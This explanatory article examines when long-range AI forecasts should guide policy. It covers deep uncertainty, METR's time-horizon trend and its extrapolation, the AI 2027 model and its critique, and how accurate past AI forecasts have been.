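# Acting on AI forecasts: when long-range projections should and should not guide policy

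## What does it mean to base policy on an AI forecast?

An AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some date, how widely people will use it, or what it will change. Governments use such forecasts when writing safety laws, funding research and planning for the labour market, and companies use them when deciding how many data centres to build. Many of the best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters' dates for AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond, and some executives say it already exists.

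Suppose two officials in one ministry read the same projection, which puts AGI three years away. The first drafts an emergency law requiring companies to get a licence before training very large AI models. The second proposes waiting two years for better evidence of what the systems can do. The second official is also acting on a forecast, though probably without having written it down, because waiting turns out well only if nothing irreversible happens in those two years and the better evidence arrives while parliament still has time to pass a law.

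(The first official has unwritten forecasts too. The projection gives a date for AGI. The law also needs it to be true that serious harm would follow soon after that date, and that licences would prevent the harm.)

Real policies divide in much the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to workers' jobs makes sense only if it is further off. They ask decision-makers to state such assumptions openly. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

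One way to tell how much a policy depends on a forecast is to ask whether the policy would still make sense if the forecast were wrong. The licensing law might be an expensive mistake if AGI is thirty years away, so to that extent it depends on the forecast. A government laboratory that can test AI systems would be useful whether AGI is near or thirty years away, so it hardly depends on the forecast at all.

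Even a forecast that everyone accepts leaves much of the decision open. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts may still weigh security against innovation differently, and that people also differ in what they are able to do and how much risk they will bear. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening also does not yet know whether a given law would cut that to 10 percent or leave it unchanged. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts, and they recommend conditional questions instead, such as how a particular investment or treaty would change the projected date.

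### Forecasts, scenarios and kinds of uncertainty

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that later events can confirm or contradict. "It will rain here tomorrow" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 70 percent chance of rain here tomorrow", though one dry day does not contradict the second. Checking it requires many days to which the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, and it should have rained on about seven in ten of them.

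The requirement that events can confirm or contradict a forecast excludes much of what people say about AI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said something similar. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes the same complaint about the annual *State of AI Report*, whose 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is hard to see what could happen in 2027 that would show whether the prediction was right. Lee contrasts this with an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which first defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's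 median date was 2050. Because only the panel defined AGI, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects disagreement about how fast AI is advancing.

An extrapolation is a forecast that continues a measured trend beyond the data. For example, a parent who marks a child's height on the door frame every birthday can extend the trend to predict next year's height. This works well at age eight but fails badly at sixteen, and the parent could not have foreseen the change from the marks alone.

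A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. A school, for example, can run a fire drill that assumes fire has blocked the main stairs without predicting that it will. The assumption is useful if staff discover during the drill that the back door sticks.

There is also more than one kind of uncertainty. One kind is risk with known odds, as in roulette. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 and wins an average of one spin in 37, so a gambler loses an average of one thirty-seventh of each bet. The gambler does not know where the ball will land, but nobody disputes how the wheel works, what the odds are, or whether it is better to win.

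RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the possible outcomes. Two parents deciding what a six-year-old should learn to earn a living in 2050 are in roughly this position. They may disagree about why some jobs last and others disappear, they have no reliable probabilities, and one of them may care more about income and the other about contentment.

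Disputes about AGI show all three kinds of disagreement. Researchers disagree about the model, since some think that enlarging present systems and training them on more data will be enough to reach AGI, while others think it needs new methods. Forecasters disagree about probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 from a large survey of AI researchers, for a related target, and a median of about 2033 from the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026, under rules that set a lower bar. The official and the venture capitalist discussed earlier disagree about values. More information does not reliably resolve these disagreements. People with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

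Some things about AI are clearer than others. Researchers have measured the computing power that developers use to train leading models, and it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues rate that trend as a robust signal and predictions of a specific year for AGI as weak ones. A single projection can contain both, and the measured part can make the rest seem more credible.

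The distinction matters because the usual way of using a forecast works well when the odds are known, as in roulette. In this approach, which RAND calls "predict-then-act," policymakers predict what will happen and then choose the best policy for that future. RAND argues that under deep uncertainty, this leads to overconfidence and to policies that fail when the future turns out differently.

### Capability, use and social effect

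"AGI by 2030" can mean at least three things, which Sarma and colleagues separate. Capability comes first, when a system with the relevant ability exists somewhere, most likely inside the company that built it. Use comes when people have built that ability into products and ordinary work. The social effect comes when the change begins to show in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast the social effect, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

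In medicine, for example, an AI system may find a promising drug in a few weeks, but the drug must go through years of clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it. Any effect on deaths from the disease will take even longer to appear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use clinical trials as their example of such a bottleneck in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They add that people too often stop at identifying the bottleneck, when the next question is whether the trials themselves could go faster.

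How long the gaps last must also be forecast, and the evidence is mixed. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the use of AI also trails its invention by decades in fields where mistakes endanger people. But factories had to be rewired and often rebuilt, whereas a company can deliver software over the internet in an afternoon. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that very capable systems would help with their own deployment. Even rapid uptake can leave most people out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

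A social effect can also arrive with almost no use beforehand. A model that helps one person design a dangerous pathogen could do enormous harm. Security officials therefore have reason to watch capability, while a labour ministry can usually watch employment and wages and still have time to respond, though perhaps not if a great many jobs went at once. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. If the two officials have different stages in mind, they are arguing about different projections.

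### Two errors, and what makes a decision reckless

An official who responds to a forecast of danger can err by acting on a danger that does not come (a false alarm) or by failing to act on one that does (a missed warning). Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, just as making a smoke detector less sensitive prevents some false alarms but means it may miss a fire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

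Which error is worse depends on how much harm each would do, and one kind of harm is easier to see than the other. If a government misses a warning and people are hurt, there will be an inquiry, but nobody will hold one for a small company that never started because of a premature law. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which error, if either, occurred. If the first official's law passes and no disaster follows, its supporters will say that it worked and its opponents will say that there was never any danger, and the absence of a disaster is consistent with both claims.

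A decision is reckless when it meets three conditions: it turns out well only if one doubtful forecast is right, it is hard to undo, and there was an easier way to cover the other outcomes. A decision to wait can be reckless too. A homeowner who lets the fire insurance lapse because the house has never burned down meets all three conditions by doing nothing. That decision is reckless even if the homeowner is lucky and the house is still standing in ten years. A decision can also turn out wrong without being reckless, such as carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry.

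Either official's proposal might be reckless under this definition. The emergency law would be reckless if it made sense only with AGI three years away, if it drove out firms and researchers who would not come back, and if a narrower law with an expiry date would have covered the danger with less harm. Waiting would be reckless if it made sense only with AGI a long way off, if the two lost years could not be recovered, and if the ministry could have spent a little in the meantime on drafting a law and hiring people able to test the systems. Changing one of these details would change the verdict. An expiry date, for instance, would make the emergency law much easier to undo, even though the forecast behind it would be just as doubtful.

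### The question in late 2026

The officials and their ministry are invented, but prominent people in the industry now make projections of this kind in public. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, gives odds for what he calls "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines the term as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg would accept that it had arrived if a system passed tests of all those tasks, and if teams of people with full access to its workings then searched for months without finding a weak point. His forecast can therefore be checked against what happens. "Full AGI", which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

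In September 2026 Legg still gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and rejected claims that it was already here, according to a *Financial Times* interview relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI within two to three years. Many laws take about that long to draft, pass and bring into force.

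In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues argued that human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will determine how fast AI transforms society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they need not dispute Legg's odds, which are about capability rather than social effect. The first official could accurately cite Legg, and the second could accurately cite Kapoor and colleagues. But the ministry could not learn from either source how much harm a newly capable system could do before most organisations had learned to use it.

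## How are AI trends extrapolated?

Some AI projections are little more than guesses, but many that reach officials are extrapolations, which extend a measured trend to a level that seems important. The best-known example uses the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are.

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only twenty minutes. The hours measure how hard the task is, but people often misread them as how long the AI can work by itself.

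### From stopwatch to trend line

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task rather than a five-hour one. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

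The AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 50 percent, whatever β is. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of success on a three-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 48-hour one. Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only a little over an hour.

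(A 50 percent horizon also does not mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.)

METR repeats this for each leading model and plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where each step up is a doubling. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. For example, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 32 months, so each doubling took about 4.9 months. METR's own line, which also includes the leading models between those two, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023.

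In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimate using a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months. But the revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

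Some of that apparent acceleration came from a change in the tasks METR used to measure the models. On the new tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. This made the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed.

In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

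### The shortage of long tasks

METR's January 2026 task set contained 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. As models improved, too few tasks remained that were hard enough to show their limits.

The error bars widened accordingly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

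A few tasks can move the result a long way. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) left out the tasks whose text is public, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

In another test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

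The human completion times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Several of the tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which would make the best models' horizons look too long.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task were really half as long as METR thought, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the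 trend line would stay the same. An error that affected only the hard tasks would change the slope. That could happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Some doublings may also be more difficult than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI take whatever shape best fitted the data. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range after 2023, which may explain some of the recent trend's speed.

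### Extending the line

If the trend continues from a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long) after 3.8 doublings and ten working years (about 20,000 hours) after 10.7. The table shows how many months this would take at each of the doubling times METR has estimated.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 2.9 months (trend since 2024) | Every 4.3 months (since 2023) | Every 7 months (since 2019) |
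|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| One working year | 7.4 | 21 | 32 | 52 |
| Ten working years | 10.7 | 31 | 46 | 75 |

Two forecasters who use doubling times of 4.3 and 7 months disagree by less than a year about when AI will manage a month-long task, but by almost two and a half years about a ten-year task. The gap grows because the difference between their doubling times adds up with each doubling, and the ten-year task is more doublings away.

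An error in the starting point, by contrast, moves every date by the same amount. If the true horizon today is 5.3 hours rather than 12, each date in the 4.3-month column is about five months later. If it is 66 hours, each date is about 11 months earlier. The starting point therefore matters a good deal to a forecast for next year, but far less than the doubling time to a forecast for the 2030s.

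The doubling time also depends on which years the forecaster counts. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure in case the faster recent trend was the true one. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low.

### A curve that reaches infinity

All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a mathematical model in which the doublings could speed up. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. It started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.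 The forecasters gave about a 40 percent probability to steady doubling and another 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

The formula for that curve takes only a few steps. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens a. The first doubling takes T₀, the next takes T₀(1 − a), the one after that T₀(1 − a)², and so on. Adding these up, n doublings take

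t = T₀ (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n and putting the result into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the horizon at the start, gives

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero. The bracket reaches zero when t = T₀/a. With T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that is after 45 months.

An ideal bouncing ball behaves similarly. If its first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce is 10 percent shorter, it bounces infinitely many times in ten seconds. In the model, the doublings shorten in the same way, and infinitely many of them fit into 45 months.

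The superexponential curve looks unremarkable at first. After 22 and a half months, the horizon would grow from 15 minutes to eight hours with steady doubling, and to 24 hours on the superexponential curve. After 40 months, steady doubling gives 119 hours, or about three working weeks, while the superexponential curve gives 474,000 hours, or 237 working years. After 45 months, the superexponential formula stops producing meaningful numbers.

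The curve reaches infinity at time T₀/a, which does not depend on the starting horizon, H₀. One reader changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

The curve also makes the two main forecasters seem to agree more than they do about what a superhuman coder requires. Nikola Jurkovic thought an 80 percent horizon of a month and a half would be enough, while Eli Lifland required ten years. If the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months, it would reach those two thresholds 28 months apart. On the superexponential curve, the gap is less than eight months because the doublings are so fast by then.

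### The critique and the reply

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model and its code. One complaint was that the forecasters had fixed the parameter a at 10 percent, without allowing for uncertainty, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. "Superexponential" only means "faster than exponential", and infinitely many curves fit that description, so the forecasters needed to justify choosing this one.

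Perhaps the most interesting of the forecasters' several arguments was that a person who can handle a month-long task needs few new skills for a two-month task, whereas going from a one-day task to a two-day task takes more. titotal doubted that this was true of people, and doubted even more that it was true of language models, because they learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. Neither side had measurements that could settle the disagreement.

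The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and it applied this speed-up to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the calculation backwards to check it against the past, it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent.

titotal then showed how little the data could decide by fitting two different curves to the same measurements. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With only eleven data points, no statistical test was going to choose between them.

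Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but accepted several points. He agreed to drop one of the arguments for the superexponential curve and acknowledged that a graph members of the group had shared as the model's prediction did not represent it. A later version treated the 10 percent as uncertain. The group's main defence was that the time-horizon calculation was the simpler of two methods and not the one it preferred.

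The preferred method, however, used the same curve for its middle stage. The forecasters had also entered their own dates in the code for the first step, which appeared to extrapolate scores on a set of machine-learning tasks. Lifland said the extrapolation had "informed" the dates.

The critique shows that the date for a superhuman coder came mostly from the forecasters' judgment, while the graphs and code made it look more like a result. It does not show that a superhuman coder was far away. Lifland himself seems to have been wary of the model, since its median was December 2028 and his own was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

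### A model with three anchors

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model's first milestone is the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

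The forecasts soon became earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Partly because of METR's revised trend, both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

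In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, because it considered time horizons a weak guide on their own. One starts from the leading AI company's revenue. It uses the past relation between revenue and AI capability, and a guess at what such a company would be earning at that point. The other, which the group prefers, starts from coding "uplift", how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

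In the uplift method, the group measures help as uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and assumes that this amount doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On these estimates, help must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of present uplift. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees at Anthropic put their own uplift at about 4. The calculation gives 13 months if the true figure is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04.

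All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This would be better evidence if the methods were independent, but the same few people chose the inputs to all of them. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of a simple version of the uplift model before settling on his numbers. They also admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

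The largest revision came three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a best guess that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. This milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, is harder to reach than the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

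It was reasonable for them to change their minds, since the estimate came from an outside organisation with access to internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. An official checking the new date could follow the arithmetic but could not see most of the evidence behind its most important input.

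### What the curves leave out

A trend line does not explain why growth should continue, so forecasters look elsewhere and have found reasons to expect both faster and slower growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budgets, but they cannot keep doing so once it uses a large part. The post therefore forecast a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027. It also acknowledged that AI might speed up its own development, which would counteract the slowdown.

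METR has seen no slowdown in the trend. This is limited evidence that the trend will continue, because a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential in its early stages. METR does not fit such curves because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Another assumption is that models that succeed on the tasks also succeed at real work. METR's older tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, but most work is messier. METR found that measured performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work rather than a program testing it. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of them useful.

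Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds horizons in this data 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's measure would suggest for the same models. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the models' METR measurements from a general index of AI capability, and because some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible.

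Even a gap as large as a factor of 33 would do little harm to a forecast if it stayed constant. That factor is about five doublings, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 22 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern holds, adding a fixed delay to the METR trend won't give an accurate forecast of real work.

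Forecasters also have to decide what level on the trend line corresponds to the milestone they are predicting. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He did so because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement required the change. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project itself says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

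Readers outside the field often read a threshold into METR's time-horizon chart without noticing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not be enough for this, even though many people work an eight-hour day, because its eight-hour tasks are those a new hire with no background knowledge could finish in eight hours. An experienced employee who already knows the project would get much further in that time.

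## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Some dated predictions about AI have already come true or failed, though nobody can check a forecast for 2035 yet. Most of these resolved predictions looked one to three years ahead. They mainly concern capability, partly because a test score is easier to specify in advance than a change in society.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a proven record on short-range questions, mostly about world events. The experts specialised in threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

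The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

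| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster can reasonably give a low probability to something that then happens, but four such results in a row are harder to excuse. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, because general progress in language models helped with all four. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake, underestimating how fast the whole field would progress, rather than four separate ones.

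Experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

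Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

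### One year ahead, in 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, drew a very different group of people. Its 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, compared the respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

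| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
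| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percent too low, and the median from after it was about 10 percent too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

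The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For four of the five benchmarks, at least three-quarters of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58 percent did.

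The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent thought the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously were more likely than not to go up, and both did. The median respondent gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would go up, but it did too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expertise.

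### The expert panel

The 2050 forecast for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as the sort of people policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

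In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems. If so, 14 percent is about two problems and 33 percent is five, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving about three more problems than the median expert expected for 2026.

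However, luck on a few problems probably does not explain the whole miss. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and sits on the panel, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent and reports a score of 94 percent on FrontierMath by September 2026. The panel's median forecast for 2030 was 75 percent, and fewer than a quarter of its experts had expected 90 percent or more by then.

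Shorter-range forecasts had the same problem. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

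The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. Reaching eight hours from the Mythos figure would take only 1.4 doublings, or about six months at METR's doubling time since 2023 and ten months at the slower one since 2019. The experts' date could be right only if the trend slowed sharply almost immediately after they made the forecast.

The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, shows how much can depend on a question's exact wording. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous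 problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

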